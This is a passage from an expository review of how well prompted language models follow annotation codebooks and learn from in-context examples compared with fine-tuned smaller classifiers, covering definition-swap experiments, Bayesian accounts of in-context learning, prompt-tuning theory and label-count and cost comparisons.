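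Confidence also did not indicate whether a definition was mismatched. The table gives averages for each definition over the datasets on which the researchers tested it. An answer counts as changed if it differs from the one given without any definition.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers changed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Twitter (narrow) | 78.5% | 23.1% | 88.1% |
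| Hate speech in Fox News comments (narrow) | 82.6% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| General toxicity (broad) | 81.1% | 9.2% | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in gaming (broad) | 76.4% | 13.3% | 88.5% |

The gaming definition lowered accuracy by more than five points compared with the right definition, but it did not lower confidence. The Fox News definition appears to do slightly better than the right ones, but the comparison is uneven because its average leaves out the Fox News comments. It was the right definition for those comments, and they were among the hardest texts.

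Casanova and colleagues call the steady confidence a calibration failure, but they note that the number probably expresses certainty given the instructions. A model that sees only a definition and a text cannot detect that the gold labels follow a different definition. High confidence is reasonable if the text clearly fits the definition in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether that definition is the right one. Human coders might notice that something is wrong and say so. *What is a protest anyway?* points out that annotators ask clarifying questions about a vague category, while a model can accept it without comment.

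### Whether swapped labels are a fair test

A codebook that labels riots "assassination" is strange, and people would probably make mistakes with it too. Neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues tested the altered codebooks on human coders. A model might also reasonably treat the new name as a misprint. Mishra and colleagues left the wording of each entry unchanged, and in Halterman and Keith's version of the Pakistan codebook, the definition of a riot begins "A riot is a violent clash". Under the label "assassination", this entry would contradict itself, and the answer "riot" would match its text.

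Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave GPT-4 and three smaller models plainly wrong definitions of entailment, neutrality and contradiction. GPT-4 declined to choose a label because the definitions conflicted, while the smaller models answered anyway. Researchers who want to know about such conflicts would be wrong to count this refusal as a failure to follow the codebook.

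Mohammadi and colleagues shuffled the correct definitions among the labels and measured GPT-4's agreement with the ordinary labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, whereas a model that followed the shuffled definitions perfectly would have scored below zero on average. The paper concludes that models generally prioritise explicit definitions, but GPT-4 mostly kept the usual meanings of these familiar labels. The definitions had more influence in specialised tasks. Shuffling them cut GPT-4's score from 0.35 to 0.17 on mental-health posts and from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech.

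Mohammadi and colleagues also made a smaller, less strange change to the definition of entailment, requiring only that the second sentence be possibly true given the first, instead of necessarily true. This should have moved many neutral pairs into the entailment category. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with either definition, which suggests that it applied the standard boundary despite the altered word. Missing a fine-grained semantic change in the rule itself is probably a more realistic danger than a codebook with scrambled names.

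The mismatched toxicity definitions are also realistic, since researchers wrote them for actual datasets, and they did change the models' labels. The narrow definitions lowered the share of texts labelled toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. These shifts were in the right direction, but it is unknown whether they were large enough, because checking would require gold labels for the same texts under each definition.

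Changing only two categories also had more effect than reassigning all of them. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of protest and rally for the US protest reports and gave no examples. Those categories cover about 87% of the reports, so a model that always output the original gold label could have scored at most 0.13 against the new definitions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.50 on the development set. Part of that score may come from ordinary confusion between the two categories, since the swap turns such mistakes into correct answers. Even so, a score this high would be unlikely if the model ignored definitions altogether.

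A fairer test would use two definitions that researchers already apply. The model would label the same reports using first the Crowd Counting Consortium's definition of a protest and then CAMEO's. If it follows the codebook, it should change its label for rallies in support of a politician and keep its labels for most other reports. Unlike a swap, this would test whether a model can move the boundary of a category, which Mishra and colleagues say their audit does not test.

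### Larger and newer models

Larger open models did not consistently follow the new definitions more often than smaller ones. On the same 200 Pakistan reports, Llama-3.3-70B matched the new definitions more often than Mistral-7B (24.5% against 6.0%), but it also matched the original mapping more often (45.0% against 15.5%). On the US protests, Llama-3-8B followed the new definitions slightly more often than Llama-3.3-70B (28.0% against 24.5%), though with so few texts the difference could be due to chance. Casanova and colleagues likewise found no steady relationship between size and rescue rate. Qwen-2.5-72B had the lowest rate of their nine models, at 27.8%.

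All these models are old by late-2026 standards. The closest test of newer ones is *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), which used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 to classify messages from economics experiments with codebooks written for human annotators. One task was to separate promises from empty talk, and two others were to judge how many steps of strategic reasoning a player had used. With the codebooks as prompts, the models agreed with the human labels on 82% to 88% of the items, though the researchers kept only items on which both annotators had agreed.

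How much the codebook mattered depended on the task. The choice of model explained most of the variation in accuracy at identifying promises, a concept the models had already roughly learned. Detailed instructions helped substantially on strategic reasoning tasks, where a label such as "level 2" conveys little by itself. Larger models made better use of the detail, while smaller ones gained no significant benefit and sometimes did worse. Changes in the prompt's formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT-5.4.

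Kim and colleagues' results with medical guidelines fit this pattern, since GPT-5 gained most on the dataset whose category names revealed least about the rules. Recent large models can therefore learn a good deal from a written definition when the label is uninformative. But both studies used definitions that were compatible with the labels. The swap tests stop at GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, so they don't show how often a 2026 frontier model would keep a label's familiar meaning when the codebook defines it differently.

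## How much a model can learn from examples in the prompt

Mishra and colleagues found that a written definition mostly failed to make a model use a label in an unusual way, but relabelled examples could. The number of examples needed depends on how strongly the model favours its usual rule and how often that rule and the user's rule give different labels.

### Examples as evidence for a rule

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a trained language model as having a prior over many possible tasks, which the prompt updates. Each document in the model's training text follows a hidden pattern, or concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that infers the concept from the first few sentences predicts the rest better. It can do the same with a prompt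 that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and breaks off after "Marie Curie was".

The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose there are only two candidate rules, R (right) and W (wrong). Each example multiplies the odds in favour of R by the probability of its label under R, divided by the probability under W. In logarithms this becomes a sum:

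log-odds after n examples = log-odds before + Σ ln [p(labelᵢ | R) / p(labelᵢ | W)]

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If the labels follow R, the average of each term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two rules, a standard measure of how far their predictions differ. An example to which both rules give the same label adds nothing. Rules that rarely disagree are therefore hard to tell apart, even if they look different when written out.

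*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves more generally that the probability of the prompt under a wrong task, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples and with the smallest KL divergence between the right task and any wrong one. Halving that divergence roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

### How many examples it takes

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a model has to decide whether two news sentences mean the same thing. Under the right rule, they do if they report the same event, the same direction of change and the same figures. The wrong rule ignores the figures. The two rules disagree on 10% of pairs. Before any examples, the model's odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule, and its assumed error rate for labels is 5%.

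When the two rules disagree on a pair, a correct label has a probability of 95% under the right rule and 5% under the wrong one, so it adds ln 19, or 2.94 nats, to the log-odds of the right rule. A mistaken label subtracts the same amount. On average, a disputed pair therefore adds 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65 nats. The rules disagree on only one random pair in ten, so a random example adds about 0.27 nats on average. The log-odds start at −ln 99, or −4.60, so it takes about 17 random examples to reach even odds.

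| Examples in the prompt | Average evidence per example | Needed for even odds | Needed for 99 to 1 in favour of the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rules disagree on 10% | 0.27 nats | 17 | 35 |
| Random, rules disagree on 1% | 0.027 nats | 173 | 347 |
| Random, 10% disagreement, 20% label noise | 0.083 nats | 55 | 110 |
| Disputed pairs only | 2.65 nats | 2 | 4 |

When the examples are chosen at random, the results depend heavily on luck. About one in six sets of 17 examples contains no disputed pair (0.9 to the power of 17 is 0.17), and with such a set the model performs as it would with no examples. Two researchers who draw random examples from the same collection could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether examples help.

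Accuracy can also stay flat while evidence accumulates. If the model always outputs the label that the more probable rule gives, it gets the disputed 10% wrong until the correct rule becomes the more probable one. Its average accuracy may barely change over the first few examples. So a test that stops at five demonstrations can't distinguish a model that is unable to learn the rule from one that needs more examples.

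Choosing disputed pairs is far more efficient, but the chosen pairs could also fit a third rule that the two-rule example leaves out. Every disputed pair in that example is "same" under the wrong rule and "different" under the right one, so apart from mistakes, all the demonstrations would be labelled "different". They would fit the rule "always answer 'different'" just as well. GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent label in its prompt, and a single demonstration made ChatGPT stricter on news sentences without making it more accurate. Adding a few undisputed "same" pairs would rule out the third rule. The best ones are probably pairs with different wording but the same figures.

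The researcher also has to find the pairs that the two rules would label differently. If both rules are written down, a model can label a sample under each, and the pairs whose labels change are candidates. If not, disagreement between several models is a rough guide. He, Zhou and colleagues used this method to choose the tutoring transcripts for their experts to explain.

A written definition also counts as evidence. If the model treats a definition as 99 times as likely to appear in the prompt under the right rule as under the wrong one, that definition provides as much evidence as 17 random examples. In these terms, the models had trouble with the swapped codebooks in the previous section because they gave the definition too little weight relative to the familiar name.

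### Where actual models depart from the calculation

An ideal learner that treats the examples as independent evidence would reach the same answer regardless of their order. But GPT-3's accuracy once fell by 37 points when two demonstrations were swapped. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text were also sensitive to order, and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. The counts in the table are for a learner without these faults, so a real model with the same prior would often need more examples.

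Xie and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the format of the prompt. Ordinary biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of examples is an improbable text by the standards of the training data. Their proof that the model will find the right concept requires each example to carry more evidence than this mismatch can obscure:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the divergence between the right concept θ* and a rival θ, summed over the tokens of one example. The right side is the error from starting each example afresh and from the separators between examples. If two rules differ by only 0.027 nats per example and the errors total 0.1, the proof does not guarantee learning even with unlimited examples, but it does not show that learning must fail either. Xie and colleagues also prove that when the concepts are too close to distinguish, the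 expected error still falls as each example gets longer, because an example's text, as well as its label, carries information about the task.

The model's prior also matters. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows that the mix of tasks in a model's training affects how quickly it settles on the true task. An annotation rule found only in one team's manual is presumably rare in that mix, so the model starts out giving it much less weight than common usage.

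### When no prompt is good enough

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use the same Bayesian view to ask when a prompt can make a model predict as well as the best possible predictor for a task. For an ideal Bayesian model, such a prompt exists if the target is a single task that had some probability in training, because a long enough sequence of examples concentrates the model's beliefs on that task.

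They identify two situations in which this can fail. The target may be a mixture of tasks, so the prompt would have to leave several possibilities open and rule out everything between them. Or the target may be a new task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mix.

Their experiments used coin flips, for which the ideal answer is known exactly. They trained two small networks, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence step by step), on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose bias was drawn evenly from all possible values. They then adapted the networks to new targets, either by searching for the best prefix to put before the sequence or by changing the weights. The prefix was either "hard", made of actual flips, or "soft", made of adjustable vectors that need not correspond to any flip.

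The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for the training mix assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is 12.5% after six flips with no heads and 25% after six flips with one, so no prompt of six flips gives exactly 20%. Genewein and colleagues tried every six-flip prompt and none reached the optimum, but a soft prefix of six vectors did.

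The second target was an even mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The predictor had to infer from each sequence which coin produced it. A prompt with mostly tails moves the model's predictions toward the first coin, which makes them worse for sequences from the second. A balanced prompt moves them toward a fair coin, though neither coin is fair. Because the model starts with a uniform prior over all biases, its posterior can't have two peaks, whatever flips the prompt contains.

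No prefix reached the optimum on this mixture, not even a soft prefix of 25 vectors. Tuning all the weights did, and on the transformer so did LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Because the prefixes and the weights were tuned on the same amount of data (256,000 sequences), the experiment isolates the effect of changing weights, which Peng and colleagues' comparison could not do.

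It is less clear how much this matters for labelling text. Applying a codebook consistently is a single task, even if the rules are complicated, so the first limit mostly doesn't apply. It would apply if the labels came in batches from two teams with different conventions and the model had to infer from the first few labels which team it was imitating.

The second limit is harder to assess because, as Genewein and colleagues concede, nobody can say precisely what is substantially new to a frontier model, whose training mix is known only indirectly. They do not count a coin bias as substantially new just because it never came up in training. A category such as "assassination, but only if the target dies" combines familiar conditions, so it is probably not new in this sense either.

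These limits have exceptions. If the training mix had contained only two coins, with probabilities of heads equally far above and below one half, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would keep both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also construct a model that treats the prompt as a program specifying a mixture, so a prompt can steer it to any mixture. They call the construction artificial, but an instruction in plain language is closer to a program than to a list of coin flips. They also show that a predictor covering every computable task could be prompted to approximate any of them, though the prompt might have to be extremely long.

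### What a prompt does to attention

A separate line of argument concerns the machinery of the transformer. In each attention layer, every position in the text distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions it can draw on, then takes a weighted average of their vectors. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed that a prefix takes some of this weight for itself and shrinks all the other weights by the same factor:

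new weight = old weight × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

Suppose a position gives 0.6 of its attention weight to "14%", 0.3 to "fell" and 0.1 to the rest of the sentence. If a prefix takes half of the total weight, these become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and "14%" still gets twice as much as "fell". No prefix can change this ratio within that layer. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the weights.

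Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix achieved 0%. In a larger model that had learned four simple tasks, including sorting a list and adding one to each number, a prefix could combine those two with 93% accuracy. When the new task was to count how often each number appeared, accuracy with a prefix was only 1%. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but cannot teach tasks that need new patterns of attention. A later version of the paper, which Genewein and colleagues quote, replaces "cannot" with "may not be able to".

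The softer wording is more accurate because the fixed ratios hold only within one layer, and a modern chat model has dozens. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a prefix at a lower layer changes the vectors that reach the higher layers, and so changes what those layers attend to.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that trained prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large language models, but the models still performed poorly. They attribute this to a trade-off between the prefix and the input. A layer's output is a weighted average of what it would have produced without the prefix and what the prefix contributes, so a long prefix reduces the influence of the input, and a short one has little effect on a long input.

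Their remedy takes the trained component out of this average and adds its contribution separately. Across six few-shot settings, it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1. This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the new component is also more flexible than a prefix.

These experiments used trained vectors rather than written instructions. Petrov and colleagues argue that the limits also apply to text prompts, since any text prompt can be written as a prefix but not every prefix can be written as text. This argument doesn't show which tasks need new attention patterns. Comparing two figures in a pair of sentences probably doesn't need them, because ChatGPT did much better on non-equivalent news sentences when simply told to answer step by step.

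### Results that say a prompt can do anything

Other theorems seem to contradict this. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that there is a transformer that can approximate, with the right soft prompt, any function whose output never changes too abruptly with the input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, show that one attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. According to *Ask, and it shall be given*, a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

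In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) construct soft prompts that make an untrained one-layer attention network with random weights approximate any reasonably smooth function. The prompt makes the network behave like a kernel estimator, a classical method that predicts a value for a new point by averaging known values, giving the nearest points the most weight. The prompt supplies the known values, and the network only looks them up and blends them. This is much like the nearest-neighbour vote that accounted for most of the gain from retrieved examples in political texts.

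The two sets of results are compatible because they apply to different situations. Some of the universality theorems let the mathematician design the network, and most allow arbitrary vectors in the prompt (a "soft prompt"). A social scientist has a network that somebody else trained and a prompt made of words. Even with soft prompts, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct simple datasets that no prompt, however long, can make a given one-layer transformer memorise. They also find conditions under which a deeper transformer can learn only functions that never map two inputs to the same output.

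The theorem does not show that prompted models cannot classify texts, although its last condition seems to rule this out because thousands of texts share a label. The theorem requires the network to reproduce exact output vectors, while a labelling system only needs to give the right label the highest score.

### Prompts made of words

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a good enough prompt of reasonable length, made of ordinary tokens, exists is NP-complete, even for one question with one correct answer. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result, and Srivastava and Yao's automatic search still found rules that greatly improved event extraction, though with no guarantee that they were the best available.

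Their other limits depend on length. A prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the model's average performance, because the prompt's influence fades as the answer goes on. If the prompt is far too long, it outweighs the question, and the model gives the same answer to any two questions with the same length and the same last token. Both theorems assume long answers, and the second requires the answer to be longer than the question, so they do not directly cover a one-word label for a whole news report. But for answers of limited length, Yu and colleagues prove that a transformer designed around a known set of questions can be prompted to give any set of answers.

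Their result on generalisation is closer to everyday practice. A researcher who tries many prompts on N labelled texts will tend to pick one that suits those texts in particular. For all prompts of up to L tokens at once, with a vocabulary of T tokens, Yu and colleagues bound the gap between the success rate on the N texts and on new ones. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))] / √N

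So N has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. The bound is very loose, however. For a 100-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 95% confidence, 1,000 labelled texts give a maximum gap of about 3, which is uninformative because the rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the maximum gap to 0.05 would take nearly 4 million texts.

A researcher who sets aside 1,000 labelled texts and tests a single finished prompt on them gets a much tighter bound. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for that case, puts the result within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, with the same confidence. The earlier bound is larger because it has to cover every prompt the researcher might have picked after seeing the texts.

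### Recognising a task or learning it

Examples can help a model without teaching it anything new. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies the task and applies what it already knows. For example, it sees film reviews with the words "positive" and "negative" and recognises sentiment analysis, as it would even if the reviews and labels were wrongly paired. In task learning, the model learns the connection between texts and labels from the examples.

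To separate the two, they tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of many sizes on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of demonstrations. Some had correct labels. Others had randomly assigned labels, so the model could rely only on recognition. In the third kind, arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols replaced the label names and the prompt did not describe the task, so the model had to learn the mapping. They drew a new mapping for each prompt because even "0" had a slight negative association for the models.

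With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for the smallest models but hardly rose with model size or more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance after eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly and gained little from more examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones.

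Learning was slower on harder tasks. When labels were arbitrary, GPT-3's accuracy rose much less with model size on entailment than on sentiment. Entailment is closer than sentiment to judging small differences of meaning, since one changed word can decide whether a sentence follows from another. The GPT-3 models are now very old, and their results are little guide to how current models perform, but the distinction is still useful.

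The test with arbitrary labels also does not measure whether a model can move the boundary between categories. A model that learns to write "1" for positive reviews and "0" for negative ones has only learned new names for categories it already distinguished. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could partly be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the examples to a concept from its training. A researcher whose definition of "protest" differs from common usage needs the model to move its boundary, and the labels of the borderline examples matter most for that.

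### Many examples, compared with tuning on the same ones

If examples are evidence, a prompt with hundreds of them should do better than a prompt with eight, up to a point. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy may plateau because further examples of a familiar kind add nothing once the model has recognised the task. It may also plateau because the added examples rarely include disputed cases, as in the illustration with 1% disagreement. Both causes would produce the same plot of accuracy against the number of examples, but adding more examples of disputed cases would help only with the second.

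Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, from one to 1,024 where the model's context allowed. They argue that earlier comparisons were inconclusive because the two methods often had different amounts of data or the tuning was too brief. To keep prior knowledge out of the test, they used artificial languages, which are sets of strings of digits or other symbols generated by a grammar. They gave the model valid strings, either in the prompt or as training data, with no instructions about what to do.

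The test was whether the model then gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings made invalid by a single edit. This isolates a small difference that changes the correct judgement. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Like d′, AUC does not depend on where a threshold is set.

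All 18 open models, which had 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, exceeded 0.99 after tuning on enough examples, such as 512. Results from prompting varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the most that fit in every model's prompt, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78 and Llama 3 averaged only 0.59. Larger or newer models did not always do better with prompting. Llama-2-7B, for instance, did better than the later Llama-3.1-8B.

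In a direct comparison of models with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually worked better than putting examples in the prompt, and its lead grew with the number of examples. Prompting came close in three of the models, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Repeating the same examples in the prompt made results worse, whereas fine-tuning normally passes over its data many times. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that repetition uses up space that new examples could fill.

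The lead disappeared when the researchers changed one to five of the original language's grammar rules and tested the models on the result. Tuned and prompted models did about equally well, and both coped only with the version closest to the original. On an ordinary entailment dataset, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that tuning also generalised better to new data, in line with earlier work. But they cite a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues in which prompts with very many examples outperformed tuning, and attribute that result to the tuned model forgetting some of its general knowledge of language.

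Prompting also depended much more on the symbols than tuning did. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that were rare in Qwen-2.5-7B's training data, prompting did worst, while tuning was affected much less. An ideal learner would treat the two versions as the same problem, but the model apparently learns a pattern from a prompt more easily when the tokens are familiar.

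These were base models without instruction tuning, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to learn better from prompts, but they expect fine-tuning to improve too, and so to remain better on data like the training examples. They did not test that prediction. A 2026 frontier model that can reason about the strings before answering might work out the grammar in a way that none of these models could.

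## What tuning a smaller model gains, and when it loses

A prompt rarely states every convention that annotators followed, and a few examples may not reveal the rest. A fine-tuned model learns these conventions from the labels, so nobody has to put them into words.

### How a label moves the boundary

Imagine a very simple classifier that compares two news sentences using a single score:

score = b + w × d

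Here d is 1 if the sentences give different figures and 0 if they don't. The probability of "same" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so the decision boundary is at a score of 0. If b starts at 2 and w at −1, the airline pair, with falls of 4% and 14%, scores 1, which gives "same" a probability of 73%.

The gold label is "different", so a training step lowers both b and w by the error, 0.73, times the step size, 0.5. The pair's score drops to 0.27. Training on a second pair of the same kind lowers the score to −0.30 and the probability of "same" to 43%, so the classifier now outputs "different". Pairs with matching figures still come out as "same", although their probability has fallen from 88% to 79%. Training on labelled pairs with matching figures would raise that probability again.

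BERT needs far more labels than a model with two weights, because it has about 110 million weights and also has to learn that figures matter. But training on each label still adjusts the decision boundary directly. A demonstration in a prompt only gives the chat model evidence for a rule, and a strong prior about the concept can outweigh that evidence.

### The annotators' habits come with the labels

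Tuning teaches consistent mistakes in the same way, but random ones mostly cancel out. If annotators mislabel one in five pairs with different figures at random, the classifier learns to give "different" a probability of about 80% and still chooses the right label. MRPC's raters, however, could not see sums of money, so a model tuned on enough of their labels could learn to ignore differences in those sums.

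A model can learn a shortcut from the labels it is tuned on. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared six ways of detecting anxiety in Reddit posts. The labels came from the forum where each post appeared, and 69% of the posts labelled as anxiety contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. Deleting the names of mental-health conditions from the posts lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on these labels by 25.4 points, the largest fall, and that of an untuned frontier model by 8.6 points, the smallest. A tool that relies on the word "anxiety" is of little use for finding people who have not yet named their condition.

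An ordinary test won't reveal these habits if its labels come from the same source as the training labels. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, argues that this favors tuned models, because the test partly rewards them for reproducing the coders' errors. If coders consistently mislabel 10% of texts, a classifier that copies their labels exactly scores 100%, while one that gets every text right scores 90%.

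### What a fair comparison holds constant

Early comparisons of tuning and prompting often changed several things at once. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that some studies had credited in-context learning with better generalisation after comparing GPT-3 with an encoder about 500 times smaller. GPT-3 was also given only a few demonstrations, while the encoder was tuned on a full training set.

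Mosbach and colleagues compared prompting and tuning on the same OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using the same 16 examples for both methods. On new entailment pairs from the same source, the two methods did about equally well. They then tested the models on HANS, where the second sentence reuses words from the first, which misleads models that rely on shared words. After tuning on the entailment task RTE, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on HANS than when prompted, and the 13-billion model scored 11 points higher, but the 30-billion model scored 2 points lower. The tuned 6.7-billion model also roughly equalled the prompted 30-billion one, so the apparent advantage of prompting in earlier studies may have come from model size.

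Results from both methods varied widely with the choice of the 16 examples. On detecting duplicate questions, a task much like paraphrase detection, only 10 of 70 tuned models beat always giving the more common answer, so 16 labels were evidently too few for that task. The OPT models are old and were not trained to follow instructions, so the study is more useful for correcting older comparisons than for predicting how a 2026 model would do.

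A fair comparison also requires similar effort on both models and suitable test data. A tuned model can look better simply because nobody refined the other model's prompt. Tuned models also benefit when the test texts come from the same source as the training texts. The encoder tuned on PAWS, for instance, lost most of its advantage when tested on other sentence pairs.

Equal model size matters for comparing methods, but less for choosing a system. Someone making that choice would do better to give each approach the same budget for labels, computing and working time, then test both on the texts the system will handle.

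### How many labels a small model needs

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labelled examples a small tuned model needs to outperform a prompted one. They tuned BERT and RoBERTa on increasing amounts of data, repeating each run 100 times, and compared them with prompted models including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. The first break-even point is where the tuned model's average score exceeds the prompted model's. The second is stricter, to allow for random variation between runs, and is where the tuned model's average minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation.

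| Task | Labels to beat zero-shot prompting | Same, allowing for luck | Labels to beat few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS, 7 categories) | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Type of question (TREC, 6) | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| Encyclopedia topic (DBPedia, 14) | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| News topic (AG News, 4) | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC, 2) | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA, 2) | 350 | 700 | 500 |
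| Sentiment (SST-2, 2) | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ, 2) | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The paper's headline average of 100 labels is a poor guide for planning. In the first column of the table, which compares the best models of each kind, the median is 195 and the mean is 680. Tasks with two categories needed many more labels than tasks with several. On MRPC, where ChatGPT did so badly in 2023, 350 labels (about 6% of the corpus) were enough for a tuned model to overtake the prompted models of 2024.

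Few-shot results varied so much with the choice of examples that tuned models sometimes never reached the stricter break-even point, which allows for this variation. On SNIPS, the tuned models did better on average after 50 labels, but they did not reach the stricter point even with all 15,000.

These numbers depend on the prompted models, most of which were small even for 2024, and on a single prompt that Pecher and colleagues developed on Mistral-7B and used for every model. Stronger prompted models are harder to match. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026), BERT tuned on about 47,000 SST-2 labels only matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few-shot prompt. On IMDB, which has longer film reviews, none of the three encoders matched it after tuning on 25,000 labels.

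### Where tuned models still lead

Valdes Gonzalez compared BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude did better than GPT-4o on all four datasets. The reported costs include running the models at January 2026 prices, but not collecting the labels.

| Dataset | Labels for tuning | Best encoder, F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, best F1 | Encoders, cost per million texts | Prompted models, cost per million texts |
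|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News (topic) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (topic) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The encoders' clearest lead was on AG News, which sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology. A report on a technology company's profits could fit either of the last two categories, and the labels show which one was usually chosen. Adding a few demonstrations per category didn't teach Claude this convention, and its F1 fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.6. Valdes Gonzalez attributes Claude's weaker result to the mismatch between generating text and choosing from fixed categories, but the study did not test that against the simpler explanation that the prompt lacked the convention.

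*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) has similar results for an encoder. Tuning raised the score on SST-2, which tests sentiment in film reviews, only from 93.0 to 94.2, but raised the score on classifying questions by type from 64.4 to 96.6. Most people would agree on whether a film review is positive, but they would be less likely to guess how a particular dataset divides questions into six types.

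Prompted models also did best on sentiment in a study of Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian, Macedonian and English texts. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) gave nine chat models short definitions of the labels and compared them with tuned versions of the multilingual encoder XLM-R. On the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, only GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small DeepSeek model consistently did worse than the encoder, which was tuned on 13,000 labelled sentences. But the encoders beat most chat models at identifying the genre of web pages and the topics of news articles and speeches. On average across all the test sets, GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked slightly above the tuned encoders, and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly below.

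Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute the lead on genre and topic to tuning, which they say adapts a model to the guidelines behind the labels. That is plausible for genre, although the South Slavic genre tests left out many ambiguous pages, which may have made the encoder look better. It is less convincing for topic, because both topic encoders learned from labels that a language model assigned, and could not have picked up human annotators' habits from them. Their good results may instead come from training on thousands of consistently labelled examples.

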